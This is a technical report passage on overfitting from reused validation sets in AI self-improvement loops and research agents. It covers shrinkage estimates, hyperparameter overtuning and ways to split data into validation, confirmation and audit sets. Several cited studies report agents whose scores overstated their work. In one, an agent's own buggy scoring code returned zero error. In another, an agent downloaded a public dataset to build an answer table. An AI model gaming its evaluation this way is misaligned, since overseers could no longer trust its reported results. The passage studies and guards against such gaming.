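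Without randomness, the $n^2$ figure does not hold against an analyst with unlimited computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that such an analyst can force any deterministic method into an error of more than 10 points within about $n \log n$ queries. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, a deterministic method can still reach about $n^2$ by deriving pseudorandom noise from the test items.

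### How much of an ordinary gain is real

Worst-case bounds are of little help to someone who finds a 2-point gain in last night's log. For that, the useful quantity is the average true effect of changes that measure as well as this one did. Suppose that the true effects of the proposed changes are spread around zero with standard deviation $t$, and that the measurement error of a gain has standard deviation $s$ (a single number here, unlike the true score $s(c)$). Measured gains then have variance $t^2 + s^2$, of which $t^2$ comes from real differences. If both distributions are normal, a change with measured gain $m$ has an expected true effect of

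$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}\, m.$$

This fraction has the same form as the fraction of a winner's lead that is real, but it applies to a gain over the incumbent. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage. With $t = 0.5$ and $s = 1.6$ points, the fraction is $0.25/2.81$, or about 9%, so for a measured gain of 2 points, the estimated true gain is about 0.2 points.

The next table keeps the error at 1.6 points, the value calculated earlier for 400 items and two versions that differ on a tenth of them. In the table, the true effects shrink, as they do once a system has made its easy improvements. The table assumes one candidate per round, the greedy gate and a fresh error each time.

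| Spread of true effects, $t$ | Real share of a measured gain | Average measured gain of accepted changes | Average true gain of accepted changes | Items needed for a real share of one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 78% | 2.7 points | 2.1 points | 110 |
| 2 points | 61% | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | 250 |
| 1 point | 28% | 1.5 points | 0.4 points | 1,000 |
| 0.5 points | 9% | 1.3 points | 0.12 points | 4,000 |
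| 0.25 points | 2% | 1.3 points | 0.03 points | 16,000 |

The decline would be hard to notice from the log, because the gate accepts half of the candidates in every row and the average logged gain only halves while the average true gain falls by a factor of about 70. Once the noise dominates, halving the true effects cuts the real share of the logged gain to about a quarter of what it was, and restoring it takes four times as many test items. Smaller edits may also change fewer answers, which would reduce the noise and slow the decline somewhat. Companies that run A/B tests, in which random groups of users see different versions of a product, have had the same problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes selection bias as increasingly relevant where systems are maturing and most innovations have small effects.

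### When the average change does harm

The calculation so far assumes that proposed changes are neutral on average. If their average effect is $\mu$, the estimate shrinks towards $\mu$ instead of zero. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) gives the general form, where $B = t^2/(t^2+s^2)$:

$$\text{expected true effect} = (1 - B)\,\mu + B\,m.$$

Let the average change lower the true score by half a point, with $t$ and $s$ at 0.5 and 1.6 as before. A candidate with a measured gain of 2 points then has an expected true effect of $0.91 \times (-0.5) + 0.09 \times 2$, or about $-0.3$ points. The greedy gate would accept it and on average make the system worse. The expected effect becomes positive only when the measured gain exceeds

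$$-\mu\,\frac{s^2}{t^2},$$

a threshold that Hu and Tang derive for loops of this kind. Here it is 5.1 points, and only about one candidate in 2,500 would reach it. In effect, a test set of this size can no longer support any acceptances. With four times as many items the threshold would drop to 1.3 points, and about 3% of candidates would pass.

Proposed modifications often lower accuracy on average. When Hu and Tang's models rewrote a one-sentence instruction for TREC, a question-classification task, the first rewrites achieved most of the easy gain, improving accuracy by 5 to 26 points on average, depending on the models. Later rewrites in the same runs lowered it by an average of 6.5 to 13.5 points.

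A large average harm does not by itself require a high threshold. In one TREC setting, the later rewrites had an average effect of $-7.2$ points and a spread of 7.1. With an error of 1.6 points, the threshold is only 0.4, because good and bad candidates differ enough to be told apart on the test set. On Banking77, a task of sorting messages from bank customers, a newer model's later rewrites averaged only $-1.0$ points, but their spread was 0.9, so the same error gives a threshold of 3.2 points. With a validation set of 16 items, the error would be nearly 8 points. The threshold would rise to about 9 points in the first setting and 77 in the second, which would in effect reject every rewrite.

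### Limits of the formula

The formula assumes that effects are normally distributed. If a few changes are far better than the rest, a large measured gain is more likely to be real than the formula implies. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) even says that breakthrough features with large effects need almost no discount. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) finds that when the average effect is far below zero and outliers are common, the best threshold moves back towards zero, because a clear measured gain then probably comes from a true outlier. This is less reassuring for self-improvement loops, because the outliers in Hu and Tang's runs were mostly disasters. The normal formula overstated the real share in the settings with the heaviest tails. A few catastrophic rewrites widen the overall spread without making small gains more likely to be real.

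Reusing the test set also changes the calculation, because an incumbent that scored well by luck makes later measured gains smaller. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops with 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted after the first were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points under a model that assumed fresh items. Each error still added to the inflation in the incumbent's score.

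The hardest part in practice is estimating $t$. Its square is the difference between the variance of the measured gains and $s^2$, and those two are nearly equal just when the correction matters most. In the example with $t = 0.5$, the variance is 2.81, of which noise accounts for 2.56. With 100 candidates, the standard error of the estimated variance is 0.4, which is more than the remaining 0.25 and therefore too large to distinguish a spread of half a point from no spread. Hu and Tang had some success using estimates from a loop's own records to shrink each winner's lead over its round. With 16 items, the average lead was 5.0 points too high before the correction and within 0.6 points of the truth after it. The estimate from any single run was much less reliable.

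Overestimating $t$ can leave the correction with almost no effect. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) reports that Amazon's central experimentation team had long given its product teams shrunken estimates, but had assumed an implausibly wide spread of true effects. The estimates were therefore nearly identical to the raw measurements until the team revised that assumption in February 2024.

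## How much overfitting has been observed in practice

Reusing a validation set can push a system's recorded score above its true score, and it can lead the system to keep a version that is worse than one it had before. An inflated score does not always lead to a bad choice. For example, if luck adds five points to every version's score, the system still picks the right version. Some studies measure the inflation and others measure how much performance is lost to bad choices, and their results differ widely. A decade of reuse did almost no harm in image classification, but in one recent automated search, none of the measured gain carried over to new data.

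### Public benchmarks before 2025

Until recently, human researchers were the ones adapting to test sets. For years they scored image classifiers on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 (10,000 small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (50,000 pictures in 1,000 classes). Every group could start from the designs that had scored well, so this was adaptive reuse on a large scale. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for both benchmarks and scored existing models on them. Accuracy was lower, but the models that did better on the old test sets generally still did better on the new ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) likewise reports that, in such studies, improvements on old benchmarks largely transfer to fresh data. Slightly harder pictures would cause a drop that affects all models about equally. Overfitting should have lowered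 accuracy most for the latest and most heavily tuned models, and so reduced their lead.

Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Contestants can submit many times and see their score on one part of the hidden data, but the final ranking depends on another part that the organisers score only once. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) write in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* that the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting despite the repeated submissions.

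Worst-case theory allows much more overfitting than has been observed. By the formula given earlier, a majority vote among 1,000 lists of random guesses would score about 7 points too high in a two-class contest with 10,000 hidden labels. Kaggle contestants had good reason not to try this because they knew other data would decide the prize. A self-improving system with a greedy gate lacks this deterrent, since it optimizes only its score on the reused data.

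Three explanations for the good results appeared in 2019. In one, Mania and colleagues pointed out that the models resemble each other and make many of the same mistakes. This similarity makes comparisons between them more precise, as it does for an incumbent and a slightly edited candidate. For two models that each classify 75% of 50,000 pictures correctly, the standard error of the difference is 0.27 percentage points if their errors are independent, but only 0.10 if their results differ on 5% of the pictures. A thousand similar models are also less likely to include one that scores well by luck than a thousand unrelated ones.

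Feldman and colleagues attributed part of the protection against overfitting to the number of classes. With two classes, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 classes it rules out only one possibility. A list of random guesses that scores above average therefore reveals much less about any single label, and its advantage per item is about 16 times smaller than with two classes. The protection is weaker against someone who already has a good classifier, because they can guess between its two most likely answers for each picture.

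The worst-case theorems assume an analyst who remembers every earlier score and combines the scores in the most damaging way. Real analysts forget old results or give too much weight to their first ones, and Zrnic and Hardt showed that such limits allow better guarantees.

### Hyperparameter search

An automated search for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which people or programs choose before training) resembles a self-improvement loop with a very limited proposer. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of such searches. Each collection contained both the validation and the test error of every setting tried, so they could replay a search and check whether it had replaced a good incumbent with a worse one. They call this loss overtuning. If $e(c_t)$ is the test error of the incumbent at round $t$, it is

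$$\text{overtuning}_t = e(c_t) - \min_{t' \le t} e(c_{t'}).$$

To compare different tasks, they divide it by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the first one:

$$\text{relative overtuning}_t = \frac{e(c_t) - \min_{t' \le t} e(c_{t'})}{e(c_1) - \min_{t' \le t} e(c_{t'})}.$$

For example, if the first incumbent has a test error of 20%, the best one 16% and the last one 17%, the search lost one of the four percentage points it had gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.25. A value above 1 means that the last incumbent has a higher test error than the first.

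About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their best improvement. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the starting point. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and more than 15% ended below their starting point. These figures exclude the roughly 38.5% of searches whose best improvement was under 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the fraction of improvement lost is unstable when the best improvement is close to zero.

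Nearly all of this harm came from selection alone. The searches in the reanalysis tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, so earlier scores did not influence later candidates. To test what adaptation adds, Schröder and colleagues (2025, as summarised by Schneider and colleagues) compared random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose the next setting. On 64 datasets, Bayesian optimization inflated the validation score more but also found slightly better models. Larger validation sets reduced the inflation from picking the highest-scoring candidate, but the inflation from adaptation could persist.

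### Research agents and hidden evaluation

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied AI agents that enter past Kaggle competitions from a benchmark called MLE-bench. Each agent repeatedly rewrites a program that trains a model, and a search rule decides which version to rewrite next. The best combination of search rule and rewriting methods raised the share of attempts that would have won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same study also showed that medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the agents had submitted the version with the best test score instead of the best validation score.

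The 9 to 13 points overstate what a perfect gate could recover, because choosing a version by its test score is also subject to the winner's curse. Some of the chosen version's advantage comes from luck on the test set, which no gate could have predicted.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues investigated why choosing by validation score worked so badly. In the earlier systems, each agent split the data itself, wrote its own scoring code and reported its own result. A lucky split could therefore make a poor program look good, and a bug could distort the score even more. In one competition, the agent had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether the person would call it a tie. The agent's code stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect numbers, and the function returned an error of exactly zero for any prediction. A search that selected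 programs by this score would have kept that program as its best candidate for the rest of the run, because no other program could have a lower error.

AIRA2 is a system that takes evaluation out of the agent's hands. Before the search starts, it divides the labelled data at random into three parts and keeps the division for the whole run:

- The agent trains its models on 80% of the data and can see the labels.
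- A search set of 10% provides the scores that guide the search. The agent sees the scores but never the labels.
- Another 10% serves only to choose the final program after the search has ended.

A separate container runs and scores every candidate. The final program is then scored on the competition's own test set, and those scores never reach the agent or the search.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 competitions, with three runs each, and measured its average percentile rank on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place. With hidden evaluation, the system averaged 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When the agents scored themselves, it averaged 56.8 and 56.3, so two more days of search did not improve its rank. They reported the benefit of hidden evaluation as 13.0 and 18.4 points, somewhat less than the differences between these averages. At 72 hours,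 removing hidden evaluation lowered the average more than cutting the system from eight graphics processors to one, which left it at 63.5.

They conclude that evaluation noise, not memorisation of the data, caused the overfitting reported in earlier work. If the agents had memorised peculiarities of the search set, programs chosen by their search-set scores should have got worse on the test set as the run continued. Those programs kept improving, and choosing the final program on the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference. After 24 hours, choosing by test score would have gained only about 4 percentile points. The team adds that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

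This is good evidence that the earlier decline was avoidable, but it does not show what caused the decline, because the comparison removed the fixed split, the hidden labels, the external scoring and the separate final choice all at once. Changing splits may not be the main cause. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments by Lévesque (2018) on 118 datasets, in which drawing new splits during a hyperparameter search improved the final model. The bugs and the scores that agents reported for themselves may therefore have caused much of the decline in the earlier systems.

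Continued improvement on the test set also rules out only the most serious form of overfitting, in which true performance falls. The search score can still exceed the true score by a growing margin while both rise. The difference between noise and memorisation matters less to someone running a gate than it may seem, because a gate that keeps a program due to a lucky split has made a false acceptance whether or not the agent memorised particular items.

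Hiding the labels does not help if the agent finds the answers elsewhere. On a different benchmark of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit accepted only six of these as clean. The agent scored 100% on a set of questions about financial reports because it had downloaded the original public dataset and built a table of the correct answers, which is contamination rather than adaptive overfitting.

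### Gaps between validation and test scores

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents under shared conditions. Each agent attempted 18 machine-learning tasks three times each, with 100 steps per run, for 324 runs in total. The agents saw only validation results. At the end of each run, the version with the best validation score was evaluated once on the test set.

Each agent's average improvement on the test set was between 0.132 and 0.193 of the metric's range. The average gap between validation and test improvement was between 0.025 and 0.045 of the range, or 13% to 30% of the test improvement, depending on the agent. The gap is an absolute difference, so test results that are better than the validation results also add to it. The average inflation therefore can't be larger than these figures and may be much smaller.

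One of the six agents was a version of Karpathy's *autoresearch* that kept its greedy gate. It came within 0.001 of the best average improvement, and its gap of 0.033 was in the middle of the range. On average, it accepted its last change at step 91 of 100, but it made about four-fifths of its validation improvement in the first half of the run. The late changes were therefore small on average. Small gains are the most likely to be luck, but these made up too little of the total to spoil the final result.

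Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured how much performance was lost by choosing by validation score under five ways of organising the search. They gave agents using the same language model 24 hours on each of 29 Kaggle competitions. Four methods combined separate attempts of up to six hours, and the fifth let one agent work in a single session for the full 24 hours. The numbers are average percentiles on the human leaderboard.

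| Search method | Version chosen by validation score | Version chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Each attempt improves the most recent version | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Each attempt improves the best version so far (greedy) | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Each attempt improves a high-scoring or little-explored version | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

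The independent attempts had the largest gap, even though they were made without any information about earlier scores. If adaptive reuse were the main problem, their gap should have been the smallest. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that the scores were not comparable because each independent attempt made its own validation split, whereas a long session can use one split throughout.

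Their attempts to reduce the gap only partly support it. With 12 hours per competition, independent attempts had a gap of 5.4 points. Starting all attempts from a simple program with a common validation procedure reduced the gap to 2.0 points, but it also made the best available version worse and did not improve the chosen version. A hidden validation split, fixed for all attempts, should have made the scores at least as comparable, but it reduced the gap only to 4.5 points and again did not improve the chosen version. The confidence intervals are wide, so none of these differences is conclusive.

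Part of the pattern may reflect how much the candidates differ. Independent attempts produce more varied programs with more independent errors, which strengthens the winner's curse but also increases the potential gain from choosing by test score. A hidden split is also less useful for independent attempts than it was in AIRA2. AIRA2 builds new programs on high-scoring old ones, so a false score can misdirect the rest of the search, whereas among independent attempts it can affect only the final choice.

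### A search that improved only its validation score

The clearest recent case of overfitting comes from *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer. Testing such agents is expensive, so the team wanted a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on a whole benchmark. They asked a coding agent to improve the selection. The agent received six models' results on 107 tasks. It could change how its program chose 32 of those tasks and how the program used the scores on those 32 to predict the full score.

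The team evaluated each method by fitting it to five of the six models and measuring its prediction error on the sixth, repeating this until each model had been left out once. The agent received the resulting error and revised its method. The team also tested every method on a seventh model and withheld those results from the agent.

A search over 34 candidate methods reduced the validation error on the six models that guided it from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which did not guide the search, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The whole measured improvement was therefore specific to the six models used in the search.

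The agent kept revising its method to reduce the average error over all six models, so all six together served as its validation set, even though each model was left out when fitting the method tested on it. Picking the luckiest of 34 methods is very unlikely to have produced this result, because an average error of 0.01 points requires nearly exact predictions for all six models at once. The agent must have adapted its methods to those models. The seventh model is a single case, so it cannot show whether the true error rose or fell slightly, but it does show that a validation error near zero did not predict how well the method would work on a new model.

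### What separates harmless from harmful reuse

A shortage of independent validation data explains the extreme cases. With 50,000 test pictures, even a million classifiers fixed in advance would all have measured scores within 1.3 points of their true scores, with 95% confidence. Hu and Tang's greedy loops, whose scores were heavily inflated, had only 16 items. The search for a task selection had 642 results, from six models on 107 tasks, but it aimed to predict the score of a new model, so it had only six independent observations. A coding agent faces the same problem if its 100 test tasks come from five software projects, since a change that suits those five may be useless in a sixth.

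The amount of independent data also helps explain why some hyperparameter searches overfit more than others. A 2019 study by Fabris and Freitas, which Schneider and colleagues cite, found that inflated validation scores were common on datasets with 1,000 observations or fewer.

A large validation set does not prevent overfitting if the agent can exploit it directly. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. When they gave agents access to this data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means, that result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. When the same kind of agent had ordinary instructions and received only a score as feedback, a fresh agent could largely reproduce its strategies from a very short description, which suggests that the strategies did not depend on details of the validation data.

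Expressive searches, meaning those that can change many things, seem most likely to overfit badly when the proposer can see the data behind the score, or when there is so little data that a few scores reveal most of it. A hyperparameter search sets a few numbers and has little room to store facts about particular test items. A program can store any number of them, so a search over programs could overfit far more. However, the agents in AIRA2 and FML-bench wrote programs, and overfitting did them little harm. They saw scores but not the validation labels. The agent that drove its validation error to 0.01 could write any method it liked and also had the results it was supposed to predict. Hu and Tang's proposer edited only instructions, but it read failed items from a very small set.

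The size of the real differences between candidates explains cases that expressiveness cannot. Random hyperparameter search is neither expressive nor adaptive, yet about one search in ten ended below its starting point. This can happen whenever the available settings differ by less than the error in the validation score. In image classification, by contrast, accuracy rose by tens of points over the years, while the standard error on ImageNet was about 0.2 points. Most agents in FML-bench were also still finding large improvements. The image classification and FML-bench results are therefore weak evidence about a mature system, whose remaining gains may be no larger than the noise.

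The explanations from 2019 only partly apply to self-improving agents. The explanation that the models are similar is consistent with the comparison of search methods, in which attempts that built on earlier versions had smaller selection gaps than independent attempts. But similarity does less to keep the recorded score from being inflated, because candidates similar to the current version also share any chance advantage it had on the test set.

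Having many classes makes it harder to work out the test answers from scores, and this protection is even stronger for open-ended tasks, at least when the proposer sees only the score. A failed repair to a program reveals almost nothing about the correct repair. However, this protection does not reduce the winner's curse, which is the same whether an item has two possible answers or a million.

The limits of human analysts are the least reassuring explanation, because some agents receive the full record of earlier experiments and need not forget anything. Perfect memory did no visible harm in the long sessions that Brilliantov and colleagues tested, which had the smallest selection gap of all. But a proposer that forgets can still overfit, because the gate's decisions alone can inflate the score, as they did in the coin-tossing example.

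## Dividing the data between search, confirmation and audit

Overfitting was worst when a small amount of data was used both to guide the search and to judge its results. Developers can avoid much of it by deciding, before the first round, which data may influence which decisions. *MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes a loop that improved a classifier of unsafe videos without dividing the data this way. The loop used the same 592 videos to analyse mistakes, choose among about 5,000 configurations and decide when to stop. The number of unsafe videos the classifier missed fell from 11 to zero, but only on the videos that had guided the search. Kim and Park recommend reserving a separate test set for final results.

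### Three roles for test data

| | Validation set | Confirmation set | Audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its results may influence | Every acceptance, and the next proposals | Whether a chosen candidate replaces the last confirmed version | Nothing in the run |
| When the system uses it | Every round | A few times, on frozen candidates | Once, after the run |
| What the proposer learns | Preferably only average scores | At most whether the candidate passed | Nothing |
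| When people may read item-level results | During the run, if they count this as feedback | After the run | After the final measurement |

The proposer also needs failures to study, so many systems set aside practice tasks that it may read in full. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026) used 110 practice tasks and 50 validation tasks to improve a coding agent. For the validation tasks, the proposer is given the average score and the identifiers of tasks its latest edit fixed or broke, but never their content.

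Even task identifiers reveal a good deal. On 50 pass/fail tasks, an accept-or-reject decision carries at most 1 bit of information, an exact score at most 5.7 bits, and the result for each task up to 50 bits. With per-task results, a proposer can combine edits that fixed different tasks without knowing what the tasks contain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their validation accuracy may therefore be too high, and they measure final performance on tasks from later monthly releases of the benchmark.

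The confirmation and audit data should be stored where the agent cannot reach them. Bertran and colleagues never place held-out data in an agent's workspace, and a separate program uses that data for evaluation after the run. Tasks from the same source, such as one software project, should all go into the same part of the split, because a change may help only on tasks from that source.

A candidate's code, instructions and settings must be fixed before the system scores it on the confirmation set, and so must the metric, the number of runs and the passing threshold. If the proposer repairs a candidate that failed, the repaired version is a new candidate, and testing it uses the set again.

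### When the confirmation set gates every round

If the system uses the confirmation set to accept or reject changes in every round, the set becomes a second validation set, even if the proposer never sees its items or scores. This happens because each new version inherits some of the luck of the accepted version before it, as in the coin-tossing example.

In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) built an agent that revises its own written strategy after studying one set of tasks. It tests every revision on a second set. A revision that scores at least as well as the current version becomes the new starting point, but the system saves it as the best version only if it beats the highest score so far. If no revision beats the original's score, the system returns the original agent.

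On WebShop, a simulated shopping benchmark, every rewrite scored lower on the second set, so the gate rejected them all. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the best score on the second set rose from 20% to 36%. But on 60 other tasks, the saved version solved 40.0% and the original agent 41.7%. With only 60 tasks, a real gain of a few points could easily go undetected, but a gain of 16 points probably would not. The gate guarantees only that the saved version scores no worse than the original on the second set, a limit that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge.

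They also ran the system without a second set on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in text form. The agent then scored 100% on the tasks used for selection and 66.7% on the test set, compared with test scores of 67.3% for the gated version and 63.6% for the original. Without the gate, the selection score overstated test performance by 33.3 points, but the chosen version scored only 0.6 points lower on the test set than the gated one.

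*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent called Arbor. In each round, Arbor takes the candidate with the best development score and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on a held-out test set. The final version's reported score comes from that same test set. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the score rose from 69.8% to 77.4%, which is four more tasks out of 53. If the two versions differ on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the difference is 6.1 points, so the gain could have come from accepting a candidate that scored well by luck. The comparison with rival agents is also biased towards Arbor, because their final versions were not chosen using the test set.

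Arbor's gain of 22 points on 300 web-research questions from BrowseComp is too large for that explanation. Jin and colleagues also froze the resulting version and ran it on two benchmarks that had played no part in the search. Its gains of 6 and 8 points on those benchmarks work like an audit.

To track how much a confirmation set has been used, the log should count one use for every candidate scored on it, including those that fail. If a new run starts from a version confirmed on the same set, its count should include all the earlier uses. If a person reads the results and then adjusts the loop, the proposer may indirectly receive more information than whether a candidate passed or failed, so the log should also record when this happens.

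### Regimes: promotions on a difference of one item

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that improves an agent answering questions about long chat histories. Each run draws 50 questions for the search and another 100 for confirmation. A candidate must first reduce the targeted kind of failure on the 50 search questions without lowering the overall score. The loop then promotes it if it scores at least as high on the 100 confirmation questions as the version it is compared with.

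The confirmation set exposed some overfitting. In an early run, the score rose by 18 points on the search questions but by only 4 on the held-out ones. In four of five later runs, the held-out score rose by 5 to 10 points. In the fifth, it rose by one point although the gate had promoted six changes, five of them to the agent's instructions:

| Change to the instructions | Questions gained | Questions lost | Net gain |
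|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The last two promotions are almost no evidence of improvement. If a candidate is as good as its comparison version and their results differ on 13 questions, it passes this gate half the time. If they differ on 10, it passes 62% of the time, because a tie counts as a pass.

Across the five runs, 16 candidates reached the confirmation set and 14 passed. Nakajima takes the fact that there were only two rejections as a sign that the set was under little selection pressure, but a threshold of zero would also lead to few rejections. The fifth run used its confirmation set seven times, once for a candidate that failed.

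The net gains in the table add up to 18 points, yet the agent finished one point above where it started. According to Nakajima, the gate compared each change with the version just before it, and the later changes reworked questions that earlier ones had already addressed. The gate may instead have compared every candidate with the original agent, which would explain why the last change gained 7 questions and lost 6, exactly the result for the whole run. The same match occurs in the other run whose sequence Nakajima gives. Such a gate lets a new change undo all earlier progress, as long as the result is no worse than the starting point.

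Nakajima proposes raising the threshold to about 2 points and stopping when gains level off. A 2-point threshold would have blocked the last two changes, but a candidate that is as good as the current system and differs from it on 13 questions would still pass 29% of the time. A better threshold would depend on how noisy the comparison is, and formal tests on confirmation data set the threshold this way. Nakajima also suggests testing the finished system on a third set, an audit set that neither the search nor the gate has used.

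### SoL-Pi: held-out results that never return to the search

In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to make a coding agent cheaper to run without making it much less capable. Their search used 535 tasks, most of them from GitHub. They held out the 51 public tasks of a different benchmark, EdgeBench, using 11 to accept or reject frozen candidates and 40 for the final evaluation. They dropped any candidate that failed and gave the search no results that could help repair it. Four mechanisms survived from 152 proposed directions.

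In Regimes, each promotion changed the version from which the next candidate started. In SoL-Pi, a line of search ends when its candidate reaches the held-out data, so a lucky result on that data cannot guide further edits. This rule can waste a good idea that fails because of a small bug. It also requires enough search data to develop a candidate fully before the held-out test.

The reported results do not keep the division as strictly. The main tables average over all 51 tasks, including the 11 used for acceptance. For each of two language models, the version labelled "Performance" is the single mechanism that scored highest on those 51 tasks, so its gains of 5.3% and 12.8% are subject to the winner's curse. The complete four-mechanism version was not picked for its score on these tasks, so its cost saving of about a third is better supported. It scored about 6% lower than the original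 agent.

### Why a smaller validation set can help

When the number of evaluations is fixed, measuring each candidate more precisely means trying fewer candidates. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) compared optimizers that were each limited to 1,500 evaluations. One was GEPA, which tries each new candidate on three training examples and scores the promising ones on the full validation set. GEPA could fully score about 7 candidates with 200 validation examples and about 13 with 100. The smaller set gave better test scores on all four benchmarks, both for GEPA and for an adapted version of *autoresearch*. If set size made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, all eight would favour the smaller set with probability 1 in 256.

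Using smaller sets to test more candidates works better when the candidates' true scores vary widely. Suppose versions differ on a fifth of the items, so the measurement error is 3.2 points with 200 items and 4.5 points with 100. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-scoring of 7 candidates tested on 200 items is on average 5.7 points better than a typical candidate, and the best-scoring of 13 tested on 100 items is 6.2 points better. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the figures are 0.41 and 0.36, so the larger set is better. The two sizes break even at a standard deviation of about 3 points. Testing more candidates has a further advantage in a loop, because later candidates can build on earlier improvements.

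Borthwick and colleagues infer that under a tight budget the best validation set size tends towards zero. Their evidence comes from short runs that started with simple agents, which still had room for large improvements. For a mature system whose candidates differ by a point or less, the calculation favours larger validation sets.

### Reused, rotating and fresh items

Developers can also reduce the scoring needed per round by changing which items they use. The next table compares three ways to use 500 validation items over 100 rounds, assuming the two versions differ on a tenth of the items. The last column includes re-scoring the incumbent, which the system must do whenever the items change.

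| Scheme | Items per round | Times the loop uses each item | Standard error of a difference | Item evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reused set | 500 | 100 | 1.4 points | 50,000 |
| Five rotating groups | 100 | 20 | 3.2 points | 20,000 |
| Fresh items | 5 | 1 | 14 points | 1,000 |

Reusing one large test set is appropriate when labelled items are scarce, running them takes few resources, and the remaining improvements are small. Reuse inflates the scores, so they need to be confirmed on separate data.

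Rotating through groups of validation data works well when evaluation takes a lot of computation and early improvements are large. *CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), which optimizes prompts for both accuracy and length, divides the validation data into eight groups and uses one per round, so scoring a candidate takes an eighth of the computation. The main runs last eight rounds, so they use each group only once. *CRAFT* groups examples by similarity and keeps a running average score for each prompt, which may favour prompts that were tested on easier groups. Random groups reduce this problem, and comparing the current and modified versions on the same group avoids it. Longer runs reuse the groups, which brings back the overfitting.

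Fresh items are best when the supply is nearly unlimited, for example when a program can generate tasks and check the answers. Borthwick and colleagues sample 20 training tasks in every round, compare three agents on them and combine the results into running ratings. They draw about 420 tasks over about 21 rounds, so repeats are rare in their pool of 6,601 database questions but common in their pool of 400 reasoning puzzles.

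Fresh items prevent luck from accumulating in the score, but they do not stop false acceptances. A candidate that is one point worse than the incumbent still scores higher about 38% of the time on 100 new items, and 24% of the time on 500. This may partly explain why Hu and Tang saw no larger final gain when they drew a new validation set in every round.

The safest place for new items is the audit or confirmation set. A confirmation set that has been reused too often can then become validation data, and old validation items can become practice tasks. Items should never move in the opposite direction, because the system has already adapted to them.

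### An allocation of 2,000 labelled items

Suppose a developer has 2,000 pass/fail items and plans 100 rounds with one candidate each. A reasonable division is 300 items for practice, 500 for validation, 600 for confirmation and 600 for the audit.

Every 25 rounds, the system freezes the incumbent and compares it with the last confirmed version on all 600 confirmation items. If the incumbent fails, the search returns to the confirmed version. If the two versions' results differ on a fifth of the items, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 1.8 points. Splitting the set into four blocks of 150 items would avoid reuse but raise the standard error to 3.7 points, enough to hide most gains. Reusing the whole set is the better choice because this schedule uses it only four times, compared with 100 times if the system ran the check every round, and each use reveals only a pass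 or a failure.

After the run, the developer compares the final version with the original on the 600 audit items. If their results differ on 30% of the items, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points. The audit would clearly show a gain of 8 points but could miss a gain of 3 points, so a developer who expects a small total gain should move items from validation to the audit.

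The confirmation and audit sets contain 60% of the labelled items but account for only about 11% of the computing time, measured in item evaluations. Over the run, validation requires 50,000 evaluations, confirmation 4,800 and the audit 1,200.

With only 200 items, the same proportions would leave 60 for the audit, with a standard error of 7 points. It would then be better to drop the confirmation set and audit on 120 items, which lowers the standard error to 5 points. The loop may keep more bad changes, but the developer is more likely to notice and can return to the original version.

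## What noisy scores do to evolutionary search

Researchers in evolutionary computation, a family of search methods modelled on natural selection, have studied noisy scores since at least the 1980s. The field's simplest algorithm is nearly identical to a self-improvement loop with a greedy gate. Theorists have worked out how much noise this algorithm tolerates on simple test problems, assuming that the error changes with every scoring. Their results therefore apply more to execution noise than to the luck a version has with a fixed set of items.

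### Terms and noise models

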